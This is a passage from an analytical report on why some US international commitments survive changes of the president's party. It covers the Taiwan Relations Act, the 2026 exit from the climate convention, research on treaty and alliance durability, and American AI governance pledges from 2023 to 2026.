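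The Supreme Court therefore left no rule about who can end a treaty, and it set aside the one ruling that had upheld Carter's power, the appeals court's judgment. In practice, the lack of a decision helped presidents. George W. Bush gave notice in 2001 and then withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. Representative Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, challenged the withdrawal, and a district court dismissed the case as a political question, according to Nevitt and Patel.

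Each time Congress accepts a withdrawal, it also gives the next president a stronger argument from past practice. In 2018 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, concluded that a president may leave a treaty on his own if international law allows it and Congress has not restricted him. Congress later imposed such a restriction for NATO in section 1250A.

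### The Taiwan Relations Act

Although the treaty ended, Congress put part of its commitment into a statute, the Taiwan Relations Act. Carter's draft bill mainly provided for unofficial relations with Taiwan, and members of both parties added provisions on Taiwan's security. The House passed the final version 339 to 50 and the Senate 85 to 4. Congress completed the bill on March 29, 1979, and Carter signed it on April 10 ("The World and Japan" Database's *Taiwan Relations Acts of 1979* (1979)).

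The *Taiwan Relations Act* (1979) promises less than the treaty if China attacks. The treaty declared that the United States would act, but under the statute the president and Congress "shall determine" an appropriate response, which could be to do nothing. The act goes further in other respects. It treats boycotts and embargoes meant to decide Taiwan's future as a threat to peace in the region, while the treaty covered only armed attack. It also says that the United States "will make available" the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself, which the treaty did not require.

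The act also kept other agreements with Taiwan in force and replaced the embassy with the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit corporation. Government employees can leave their agencies to work there, keep their pension and insurance benefits, and return afterward. Congress thus restored much of a normal diplomatic relationship without the formal recognition that Beijing opposed.

The arms provision is still in the U.S. Code. The act has survived seven party turnovers, compared with three for the treaty, and no president can end it by sending a notice. But it sets no quantities or delivery dates, so presidents have wide discretion over how generously to carry it out. In 1982 Ronald Reagan told Beijing that the United States intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually, which required no change to the law. Congress could write arms sales and an office into a statute much more easily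 than a promise to go to war.

### The climate convention from 1992 to 2025

George H. W. Bush signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992 and sent it to the Senate on September 8, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1992). The Senate unanimously consented to ratification on October 7. Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky Republican who later led his party in the Senate, praised Bush that day for an approach that would protect jobs and the environment (U.S. Senate, *Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 1992). The United States became the first industrialized country to ratify the convention.

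The climate treaty was easy to support because it required little. Members had to count their greenhouse gas emissions and draw up national programs, and industrialized countries also had to describe in detail how they would limit emissions. The League of Conservation Voters, an American environmental group, complained in its *1992 Scorecard Vote* (1992) that American negotiators had insisted on removing timetables for cutting carbon dioxide. In his statement on ratification (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library), Bush said he was confident that existing laws and programs, including the Clean Air Act and a new energy law, would let the United States lead on the issue, and he did not ask for a new law to limit emissions.

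The Senate was much less willing to accept binding cuts. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any further climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or require cuts from rich countries without commitments from developing ones (U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997)). Bill Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol, which required such cuts, but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

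The United States stayed in the convention itself throughout. *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026) reports that in his first term Trump decided against leaving it. By the end of 2025 the convention had survived six party turnovers, as many as the Montreal Protocol, and a list of the most durable US commitments at that time could reasonably have included both.

### The January 2026 memorandum

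On February 4, 2025, Trump ordered Secretary of State Marco Rubio to review every treaty to which the United States was a party and every intergovernmental organization it belonged to and supported. Rubio had six months to recommend which to leave. Trump's memorandum of January 7, 2026 listed 66 bodies, including the climate convention. The text in the Federal Register does not list NATO, the Nonproliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Montreal Protocol.

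Most of the 66 entries on the withdrawal list are not treaties. Besides the UN offices, many are informal groups, the legal scholar Jean Galbraith points out in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026). The list ranges from the International Cotton Advisory Committee to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes them collectively as no longer serving American interests, and Galbraith notes that the administration gave no specific reasons for choosing each one.

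The Montreal Protocol's absence from the list is some evidence that the administration saw less reason to leave it. Officials were clearly looking at environmental agreements, since Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) counts 18 listed bodies concerned with climate, biodiversity or clean energy. But without published reasons, it is impossible to tell whether they decided to keep the protocol or had not decided to leave it.

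The memorandum also says that Trump's review of Rubio's findings "remains ongoing", so the United States could still leave bodies that are not on the list. The Group of States against Corruption, a European monitoring body that the United States joined in 2000, was not among the 66. The administration gave notice that it was leaving in September 2026 and was considering further withdrawals, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026).

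### A muted Senate

Republican senators did little to defend the convention. Chuck Grassley of Iowa, one of two sitting senators who were serving in 1992, said he thought he would support Trump (Davidson 2026, *Senate Republicans shrug off Trump UN climate withdrawals*). Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who had expressed concern about climate change, declined to comment. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana and Thom Tillis of North Carolina said they needed to study the decision.

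Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who chairs the Senate environment committee, was not surprised. She told Davidson that environmentalists had taken the treaty far from its original purpose and that her committee would focus on the domestic environment. Her explanation fits the Senate's record reasonably well. Senators had agreed unanimously to a convention that called for plans and reports, but many Republicans came to see it as the foundation for the Paris Agreement and for climate payments to other countries.

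Cassidy's answer shows how indirect the business interest was. He said companies in his state wanted to show European customers that their goods were made with relatively low emissions. By contrast, his Louisiana colleague John Kennedy could point to a coolant factory in their state when he sponsored the AIM Act.

### Leaving and coming back

Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on Capito's committee, argued that leaving a treaty the Senate had approved required the Senate's approval. Sue Biniaz, a former State Department climate negotiator, told Carbon Brief that his view went against established practice and mainstream legal opinion. Congress had passed no law restricting withdrawal from the convention, so a court would have less reason to intervene than in a dispute over NATO.

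The one-year notice period ends on February 27, 2027, and the United States will then cease to be a party to the climate treaty unless Trump changes his mind (Schonhardt, 2026, *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty*). The next president takes office almost two years after that date, too late to cancel the notice. Democrats made gains in the November midterm elections, but a bill to stop the exit would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

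The United States had largely stopped taking part before it gave notice. It failed to report its emissions in 2025 and stopped paying its share of the convention secretariat's core budget, typically about 22 percent. At the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, a delegation of 18 House members called for renewed cooperation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that one of them, Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, predicted that the country would need a Democratic president in 2029 to lead on climate again.

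Whether that president could rejoin without the Senate is disputed. Galbraith thinks the 1992 consent is still valid, and told Schonhardt that otherwise one president could "forever cancel the act of the Senate". Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor, agrees and cites precedents. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and rejoined in 1980, and it has rejoined UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice, each time without new approval from Congress.

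These precedents support Galbraith's case but do not settle it. The United States joined both organizations under resolutions that Congress passed by simple majorities, so the precedents don't show that a two-thirds Senate vote also remains valid after withdrawal. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge researcher on climate negotiations, thinks that rejoining would require a new Senate vote and that there is therefore "no way back now".

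### The convention and the Montreal Protocol

The convention and the protocol had the same constitutional form. Both had unanimous support in the Senate and nearly universal membership, and a party could leave either on a year's notice. They differed in what they required and in who would lose if the United States left.

| | Montreal Protocol | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|
| Senate consent | 83–0 in 1988 | Unanimous in 1992 |
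| Party turnovers survived by the end of 2025 | Six | Six |
| Main obligation | Phase out listed chemicals by fixed dates | Report emissions and plan to limit them |
| Industry support | Strong among makers of substitutes | Divided and mostly indirect |
| Main implementing statute | Title VI of the Clean Air Act | No dedicated law limiting emissions |
| Trade penalty for leaving | Loss of trade in controlled chemicals with members | None |
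| US status in December 2026 | Party | Party until February 27, 2027 |

The protocol created markets for particular products, and the companies that made them had reason to defend it. The convention set no limits that could create such markets. Some large companies, including ExxonMobil, urged Trump to stay in the Paris Agreement in 2017, but they could sell the same fuel whether or not the United States belonged. Coal producers and other companies that expected to lose from climate policy had a clearer reason to lobby against it.

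Congress came closest to a general limit on greenhouse gases in 2009, when the House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. The Senate never voted on it. Later administrations relied mainly on the EPA's general powers, which a successor could use differently. If Trump left the Montreal Protocol, American companies would still face the limits in Title VI of the Clean Air Act and the AIM Act. No comparable law limits their carbon dioxide emissions after withdrawal from the climate convention.

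Leaving the convention also carries no automatic trade penalty. The European Union now charges importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and certain other goods, whether or not the exporting country belongs to the convention.

Light obligations help to explain why the United States has stayed in the Nonproliferation Treaty, but they do not guarantee that a treaty will last. The convention required no specific cuts in emissions, and Trump left it anyway. Hostility to climate policy does not fully explain his decision, because he has stayed in the Kigali Amendment, whose main purpose is to slow global warming.

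But the comparison can't show which of the protocol's advantages mattered most, because the convention lacked all three. The advantages may also share a cause. A few companies made CFCs and could develop substitutes, while carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel throughout the economy. That difference made it much easier to win over industry, pass a statute and threaten trade restrictions over CFCs. Some of the protocol's durability may therefore come from the problem it addressed, and copying its legal design would not reproduce that part.

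## Which features go with survival

When Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the climate convention, the convention had survived as many changes of the president's party as the Montreal Protocol had. Past survival is a poor guide to whether a commitment will survive the next change, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose a commitment has the same chance p of ending at every party turnover. Its chance of surviving n turnovers is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long run of survivals would be unlikely if p were large. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make the observed run less than 5 percent likely, which leaves an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). NATO has survived 11 turnovers, so the upper bound on its p is about 24 percent.

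| Commitment | Party turnovers survived | Upper bound on the chance of ending at each |
|---|---|---|
| NATO membership | 11 | 24 percent |
| Nonproliferation Treaty, since it entered into force in 1970 | 8 | 31 percent |
| Nuclear promise to Japan, since the 1975 joint statement | 8 | 31 percent |
| Montreal Protocol | 6 | 39 percent |
| Climate convention, at the end of 2025 | 6 | 39 percent |
| Taiwan defense treaty, in 1978 | 3 | 63 percent |
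| Kigali Amendment, since US ratification | 1 | 95 percent |

These figures are upper limits. The true chances may be much lower, but the record can't show that. An alliance with a 20 percent chance of ending at each turnover would still survive eleven of them about one time in twelve. NATO's upper limit would fall to 5 percent only if the commitment survived 59 turnovers, or about four centuries at the pace since 1949.

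The calculation also treats every turnover as an equally hard test. Nine of NATO's eleven turnovers brought in presidents who supported the alliance, so they are weak evidence about what happens under one who doesn't. If only Trump's two arrivals count, n falls to 2 and the ceiling rises to 78 percent. Combining the commitments for a larger n would not help much, because the same few presidents decided whether to keep each one.

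The table also counts a turnover as survived as soon as the new president takes office, which is too early. The climate convention is counted as surviving the turnover of January 2025, but the United States gave notice of withdrawal 13 months later. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so other commitments could still be ended during it. Without the 2025 turnover, NATO's ceiling would be 26 percent, and the ratified Kigali Amendment would have no completed test. The ceilings for the survivors are also too favorable because these commitments were selected for study because they survived.

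### Whether treaties outlast executive agreements

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared Article II treaties with executive agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off *Treaties in Force*, a list the State Department publishes regularly, and used survival analysis to estimate the chance that an agreement still on the list would drop off in a given year. Treaties were less likely to drop off than executive agreements, even after adjustments for the president in office, the subject, the partner country and the degree of divided government. Nyarko concluded that a treaty signals to other countries that the commitment is more serious.

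Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that the analysis left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many executive agreements are short on purpose. The United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on surplus farm products in about a decade, changing the goods and quantities each time. In the analysis, each replacement counts as the end of an agreement, even though the cooperation continued. In a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of them involving the United States, Koremenos found that American executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed end date. They also tended to cover subjects where conditions were hard to predict, such as commodity prices.

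A fixed term can make cooperation possible. The 1962 coffee agreement divided exports among producing countries, and African producers, whose output was growing, would not have accepted Brazil's large share forever. Because the agreement expired, governments could renegotiate the shares, and Brazil's fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent by 1983. The Nonproliferation Treaty also started with a 25-year term, and its parties later made it permanent.

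Koremenos's criticism especially weakens Nyarko's result as evidence about party turnover. An agreement that expires on schedule and one that a new president withdraws from both disappear from the list, but only the second is a broken commitment. Nyarko's result therefore shows that treaties stay in force longer on average, but not that presidents are less willing to leave them.

Even with better data on end dates, comparing treaties with executive agreements could mislead, because presidents may choose the treaty form for commitments that already have wide support and can win 67 votes in the Senate. Suppose 100 agreements have wide support and 90 of them will last, while another 100 have narrow support and 50 of them will last. The president sends the Senate 80 of the first group and 10 of the second, and concludes the rest as executive agreements. If the form has no effect on survival,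 77 of the 90 treaties will still last (86 percent), compared with 63 of the 110 executive agreements (57 percent), because a larger share of the treaties had wide support.

Nyarko's adjustment for divided government only partly deals with this, because it measures the balance of parties in Washington, not support for a particular agreement. American practice suggests that the problem is real. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) argues that as the parties have moved apart, presidents have relied more on executive agreements and nonbinding commitments, which do not need votes from the other side and are easier to leave. Her main example is the Iran deal. Some White House officials at first expected moderate Republicans to support it, but it became a party issue before the 2016 primaries, and a different legal form would not have won their support.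 Trump left the deal in 2018.

The treaty procedure may still have an effect if it makes presidents seek support they would not otherwise have sought. Truman's officials drafted a resolution with a Republican senator before they negotiated the North Atlantic Treaty, and supporters of the Kigali Amendment accepted a declaration about China that let more Republicans vote for it. In both cases the other party had a part in the commitment because approval required two thirds of the Senate. To separate this effect from selection, a study would have to measure support both before and after the president chose the form of the commitment.

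### New leaders with different supporters

Research on alliances comes closer to testing party turnover directly. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) uses bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001 to test whether countries abandon alliances when power passes to a leader who depends on different groups in society. Non-democracies were more likely to end alliances before their scheduled dates after such a change, but in democracies it had no effect on the chance of an early end.

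The study covers only alliances between two countries, so it leaves out NATO. It also averages over all democracies, although few commitments anywhere depend as much on one person's signature as American treaties do. The end of the Taiwan treaty fits the finding better than it first appears to, because Carter, a Democrat who had replaced a Republican, ended it to complete an opening to Beijing that Nixon, a Republican, had begun. A commitment can also end because both parties share a goal that matters more to them.

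Leeds and Savun (2006), in *Premature Alliance Termination*, followed 304 bilateral alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. About 34 percent ended because a member violated them, 25 percent because the members replaced them with a new agreement, 16 percent because they had served their purpose, and 11 percent because a member lost its independence. They found that alliances were more likely to end early when a member's power or political system had changed since the alliance began, when the outside threat had fallen, or when a member had found a new ally. NATO is again an exception, because it grew after its main threat, the Soviet Union, collapsed in 1991.

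*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the test to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were again at least as steady as other countries, and often steadier, when leaders with new supporters took over. The exception was trade, where new leaders changed policy in democracies too.

The data cover countries with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. In a 2023 interview, *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, Mattes gave two reasons for this consistency. Leaders in a democracy need support from a large part of the population, so a new president usually shares some voters with the last one. Legislatures, courts and officials can also slow or block changes that a new leader wants. Mattes said Trump stayed in NATO during his first term partly because Congress had voted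 in support of it.

Both reasons could weaken. Mattes warned that in a polarized country, a new president may have little to gain from voters in the middle and may want to undo a predecessor's policy simply because of who made it. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to judge a president's response to an imagined crisis, with Kamala Harris as president for half of them and Trump for the other half. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. If voters judge foreign policy this way, a president who leaves a popular treaty may lose few supporters. The steadiness in the 1919–2018 data may therefore reflect political conditions that have partly disappeared in the United States, though Myrick adds that US parties still disagree less about foreign policy than parties in many other democracies.

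### Leaving international organizations

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, take a longer view, with 488 exits from international organizations since 1914. Their data span 198 countries and 534 organizations, each with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. About a fifth of the exits were suspensions. The rest were withdrawals, of which they count 387 up to 2022, or three to four a year in the whole world.

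Some scholars see most withdrawals as a form of bargaining. A member whose preferences have diverged from the other members', or whose power is declining, threatens to leave to get changes while it still has influence. About 90 percent of threats do not end in withdrawal. In 2018, for example, Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs for American mail, and canceled the notice before it took effect. About half of the countries that do leave an organization later return. The United States left UNESCO under Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left under Trump, returned under Biden, and is due to leave again on December 31, 2026.

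The 90 percent figure covers threats by every kind of government against every kind of organization, so it doesn't imply a 10 percent chance that Trump will carry out his threats against NATO. He has carried out a large share of his threats, including those against WHO and the Paris Agreement. The count of withdrawals also ends before his second term and relies mainly on press reports, which may miss quiet departures from obscure bodies.

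Nationalist and populist governments have not been consistently more likely to withdraw from organizations, and countries have been neither more nor less likely to leave those with strong institutions and enforcement powers. A secretariat and a rulebook therefore can't be assumed to keep a member from leaving. But this second finding concerns only the strength of the organization itself, not the offices and bases that a country would have to close at home.

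The United States was somewhat selective in 2026. It belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organizations, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful were on Trump's list of 66 bodies. The list left out the largest organizations in which Washington has the most control, such as the World Bank. The two researchers suggest that officials at the State Department and elsewhere may have resisted a longer list, though the evidence is indirect.

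A country that leaves a treaty can lose cooperation from the members that remain. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt, 2023) used the UN's records of multilateral treaties to compare two groups of countries before and after a withdrawal: those that remained in the treaty and those that had never joined. Only the remaining members pulled back, ratifying 7 to 8 percent fewer treaties with the country that left. This suggests they were reacting to the withdrawal, since a general decline in the leaver's cooperation should have affected both groups. The drop was larger when the withdrawal attracted more public attention.

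Such a penalty is real but easy for a president to ignore, because it consists of agreements that never happen, spread over many years and subjects, and no company can point to a sale it lost. The losses from leaving the climate convention are also easy to ignore. The Loop's *US withdrawal from major environmental international organisations weakens its credibility* warns that other countries could lose American satellite records of forests and measurements of carbon dioxide. Scientists would suffer most, and they have far less influence over a Republican administration than air conditioner manufacturers do.

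### Policies that create their own defenders

Political scientists use the term *policy feedback* for the way a policy changes the politics around it. Paul Pierson, who developed the idea in the 1990s, argued that a program gives people resources and reasons to organize. They arrange their lives or businesses around it, so ending it takes away something they already have. Pierson used this to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut their countries' welfare programs much less than they had hoped.

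Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) compares reforms that Congress passed against the wishes of powerful interests and asks why some lasted and others didn't. The 1978 law that deregulated American airlines lasted because it abolished the old regulator's powers and airlines rebuilt their networks for open competition. The 1986 tax reform closed loopholes in return for lower rates, but it gave no comparable group a stake in keeping them closed, and later Congresses opened new ones. On this account, a reform is safest when it breaks up the institutions that served its opponents and leads other people to invest in the new arrangement.

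The Montreal Protocol fits this account well. By the time Republicans proposed repealing the American law in 1995, much of the industry had a financial stake in keeping it. Rabe also describes a lasting community of experts from companies, governments and universities who guided the protocol's later changes. NATO's defenders were of a different sort, generations of officers who made their careers in a joint command that did not exist when the Senate approved the treaty. The climate convention, by contrast, required mostly plans and reports, and few Americans had to build anything to comply.

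Feedback is hard to separate from the support that made a policy possible. DuPont changed its position a year before negotiators finished the protocol, so its support helped cause the treaty. More generally, governments rarely join institutions that would require them to do things they don't intend to do, according to a 2013 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The best evidence for feedback is therefore later behavior that responded to the commitment itself, such as the industry's testimony in 1995 or Hillphoenix's hiring for the supermarket refrigeration deadlines.

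Commitments also mobilize the people who lose from them, a point that Duck of Minerva credits to the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin. Strawberry growers and grocers organized because a rule was about to cost them money, and each group won a delay. Arias argues in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that announcing a withdrawal works mainly as a signal to the leader's own supporters. American exits are therefore likely to make Republicans less favorable to the particular agreements Trump has left, which would make it harder to rebuild support in both parties.

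### Seven commitments compared

The cases suggest adding two features to the original four. One is that the commitment requires the United States to give up little. The other is a penalty for leaving, such as losing trade or bases, or prompting other countries to leave one after another. The ratings below describe the survivors today and the other two when the president gave notice.

| Commitment | Bipartisan constituency | Domestic industry benefit | Treaty form | Institutional embedding | Low cost | Penalty for leaving |
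|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO membership | Strong | Some | Yes | Strong | No | Some |
| Nuclear umbrella | Strong | Little | No | Strong | No | Some |
| Nonproliferation Treaty | Some | Little | Yes | Some | Yes | Some |
| Montreal Protocol | Strong | Strong | Yes | Strong | Partly | Strong |
| Kigali Amendment | Some | Strong | Yes | Some | Partly | Little until 2033 |
| Taiwan defense treaty (ended 1980) | Strong | Little | Yes | Little | No | Little |
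| Climate convention (notice given 2026) | Little | Little | Yes | Little | Yes | Little |

A feature is necessary if no commitment survives without it, and sufficient if every commitment that has it survives. Seven cases are too few to prove either claim, though a single counterexample would disprove it. Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations are missing from the table. The ratings are also judgments by someone who knows how each case turned out and may therefore rate the survivors too highly.

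Treaty form, the easiest feature to judge, is neither necessary nor sufficient for survival. The nuclear umbrella has lasted for decades as a political promise, though always alongside a defense treaty. Both of the commitments that ended were Article II treaties, as were the arms treaties that George W. Bush and Trump withdrew from. Treaty form may still help by forcing presidents to find support in both parties early.

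All five survivors have at least some support of that kind. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a defense research group, goes further and says a policy needs buy-in from both parties to outlast an administration. The table is consistent with this, but the many small organizations the United States still belongs to may not be. It seems unlikely that each has organized supporters in both parties, and some probably survive because no president has thought about them. But obscurity doesn't reliably protect an organization, as the January 2026 listing of the International Lead and Zinc Study Group showed.

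Support in both parties was also not enough to save the Taiwan treaty. Supporters in Congress need time or a legal means to stop a president, and Carter gave Taiwan's supporters almost no warning. The law allowed plenty of time to defend the climate convention, but few Republican defenders were left by 2026, even though the Senate had approved it unanimously. A commitment needs support when a president tries to end it, and the original vote can be a poor measure of that support.

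Only the two agreements on chemicals strongly benefit domestic industry. NATO, the umbrella and the Nonproliferation Treaty have lasted much longer without firms whose profits depend on membership, so industry benefit isn't necessary for survival. Neither of the failed commitments in the table offered much to industry, so the table can't rule out that industry benefit is sufficient, but trade policy provides a counterexample. Many American companies had built their supply chains around the North American Free Trade Agreement, and Trump still forced a renegotiation and replaced it. This fits Leeds and Mattes's finding that democracies change course most readily on trade. A policy that makes some companies richer usually makes others poorer, and a new president can side with the companies it hurts.

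Institutional embedding matches the outcomes more closely than any other feature in the table. The survivors have at least some of it, and the two treaties that ended had little. But the match is partly misleading, because the United States withdrew most of its troops from Taiwan before ending the treaty. The low rating for 1978 therefore reflects a decision to leave that was already under way. Embedding delays a president who wants to withdraw quickly, as Carter found in South Korea, but it can't stop several administrations from dismantling a commitment piece by piece. American specialists had also worked inside WHO for decades, yet the government recalled them within a year.

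The Nonproliferation Treaty supports the argument that commitments last when they require little. Koremenos similarly argues that some human rights treaties may remain in force indefinitely because they are too vague to require much. But the climate convention also required little. Leaving it saved the government little, but let Trump show his supporters that he rejected climate policy. Light obligations protect a commitment only if abandoning it has no political value. Demanding commitments can also survive, as NATO has.

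A penalty for leaving is most effective when it falls on people who can reach the president. If the United States left the Montreal Protocol, the treaty's trade ban would close foreign markets to identifiable American companies. Schmidt's penalty, by contrast, is spread across the government's future dealings with dozens of countries. The Kigali Amendment has survived so far although its trade ban has not begun, which suggests that a penalty isn't necessary. Nor does a penalty seem to be sufficient, since Britain left the European Union even though its exporters faced new barriers in their largest market.

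No single feature explains all seven cases, but a combination of two fits six of them. NATO, the nuclear umbrella and the two chemical agreements each have supporters in both parties, and leaving would hurt influential Americans, such as officers with a joint command or companies with factories. By 1978 the Taiwan treaty had only the first of these features, and the climate convention had neither. The Nonproliferation Treaty does not fit, because few Americans would lose directly if the United States left. It seems to last because no president has seen anything to gain by leaving. Since this explanation comes from the same seven cases, it still needs to be tested on others.

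### Staying bound and keeping the promise

The large studies all measure formal survival. Depending on the study, an agreement counts as surviving if it remains on a list, if no member has ended it early, or if the country has not withdrawn. None of these measures would show that a government had stayed in an agreement but stopped doing its part. One example outside the seven cases is the World Trade Organization. The United States is still a member, but under both parties it has blocked the appointment of judges to the body that hears appeals in trade disputes. That body has been unable to decide any appeals since December 2019.

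Comparing duties within one treaty is a better way to study performance, because they share the same legal form, Senate vote and penalty for leaving. Under the Nonproliferation Treaty, the United States has kept its promise not to give away nuclear weapons, which serves its own interests, but has done much worse on disarmament, which would require some sacrifice. The sacrifice a duty requires therefore explains a good deal about performance, though it explains little about formal survival once the climate convention is included.

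The agreements on chemicals suggest that commitments are also more likely to survive when they don't depend on agency discretion or new money from Congress. Under an administration that wanted looser rules, the HFC limits written into the statute have held, while the equipment deadlines left to the EPA's discretion have slipped. Payments to the Multilateral Fund, which need new money from Congress, have stopped. The American share would be too small to matter in the federal budget, but the fund's direct beneficiaries are factories and governments abroad, and American companies benefit indirectly.

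The United States therefore seems most likely to keep a commitment when a law states the duty in numbers, when carrying it out needs no new decision each year, and when someone in the country would lose money if the government stopped. NATO meets the first condition only in part, because no law could specify how a president must respond to an attack. The nuclear umbrella meets none of them. In peacetime, the United States carries it out by consulting allies, holding exercises and keeping weapons ready, but only a war would show whether a president would keep the central promise.

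Allies have to guess whether US commitments will last, and American politics affects their guess. Lauren Sukin and Helen Webley-Brown found that rising polarization in the United States lowers foreign confidence in its commitments, including its nuclear guarantees, according to *America's deep political divisions eroding trust, new study finds*, from Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations. The effect did not depend on which party was in power. An ally that trusts the current president may still doubt the next one, and it has to look more than four years ahead when deciding whether to build a nuclear weapon.

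## American pledges on AI from 2023 to 2026

American pledges on artificial intelligence are much newer than the commitments in the earlier cases, and most are weaker in form. In 2019 the first Trump administration supported general AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich democracies. The more specific pledges date from 2022 or later, so they have been through at most one change of the president's party, from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025.

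None of the American pledges on AI from 2023 to 2026 is a treaty in force for the United States. The Biden administration came closest in September 2024, when it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but it left office without ratifying the convention. A signature alone doesn't oblige a country to carry out a treaty.

Some of the best-known pledges are promises that companies made to the White House, not promises by the United States. A new president therefore has nothing to withdraw from, but can lose interest in whether the companies keep their word.

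### Company promises to the Biden White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledges on July 21, 2023. They agreed to let outsiders as well as their own staff test new models before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September. A White House fact sheet from the time, copied on Longterm Wiki, describes the commitments as steps to take while the administration worked on regulation.

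The commitments were written to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects take effect. Congress has passed no such law, so the 2025 change of administration did not formally end them. But a few weeks after Biden left office, Anthropic removed them from a page on its website. When reporters noticed, the company said it still stood by them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on how well they kept their pledges, using publicly available evidence. On average, they earned little more than half of the possible points, and 11 earned none for protecting model weights. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so the scores partly reflect how much they disclose.

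### The executive order of October 2023

Biden went further on October 30, 2023, with Executive Order 14110. It mostly instructed federal agencies, but it also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department and share its safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but did not finish it before the election.

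The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was signed. Three days later, he told agencies to find and undo actions taken under it that hindered American dominance in AI. An executive order has no notice period and no other parties, so a new president can cancel it within hours.

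The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, an older statute that supports AI research and technical standards, was harder to remove. It is part of the same defense authorization act that delayed Trump's withdrawal of troops from Germany. Congress passed that act over his veto on January 1, 2021. The AI provisions are still in the U.S. Code, where the editorial notes reproduced by CustomsMobile list them alongside Biden's order.

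### From Bletchley to Paris

Two days after Biden signed his order, the United States joined China, 26 other countries and the European Union in a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They recognized that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to work together to understand the risks. The declaration is a political commitment that sets no deadlines or measurable duties.

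At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the next administration refused to sign a statement calling for "inclusive and sustainable" AI, though about 60 countries did. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry.

Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley meeting, also refused to sign the Paris statement, complaining that it said too little about national security and was vague about global governance. Refusing to sign therefore did not necessarily mean abandoning the Bletchley declaration, which the Trump administration never formally renounced. The administration also endorsed another voluntary declaration at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The Bletchley declaration has survived mainly because governments can ignore it without formally withdrawing.

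### The renamed institute

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and put it inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release.

No statute specifically required the institute to exist, and many observers expected Trump to close it after he revoked Biden's order. Instead, in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that others had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center would still examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies.

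OpenAI and Anthropic continued to work with the center. The office and some of its testing survived the change of administration, but the office had a new purpose. An ally that had valued the institute as a partner in international safety work could reasonably say it had lost part of what the United States promised.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the Nonproliferation Treaty's review conference that humans would stay in control of every action critical to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The State Department included the same principle in the first version of a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the version that other countries joined that November.

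China first made such a pledge on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House's account, they agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was political and included no means of checking how either country designs its command systems.

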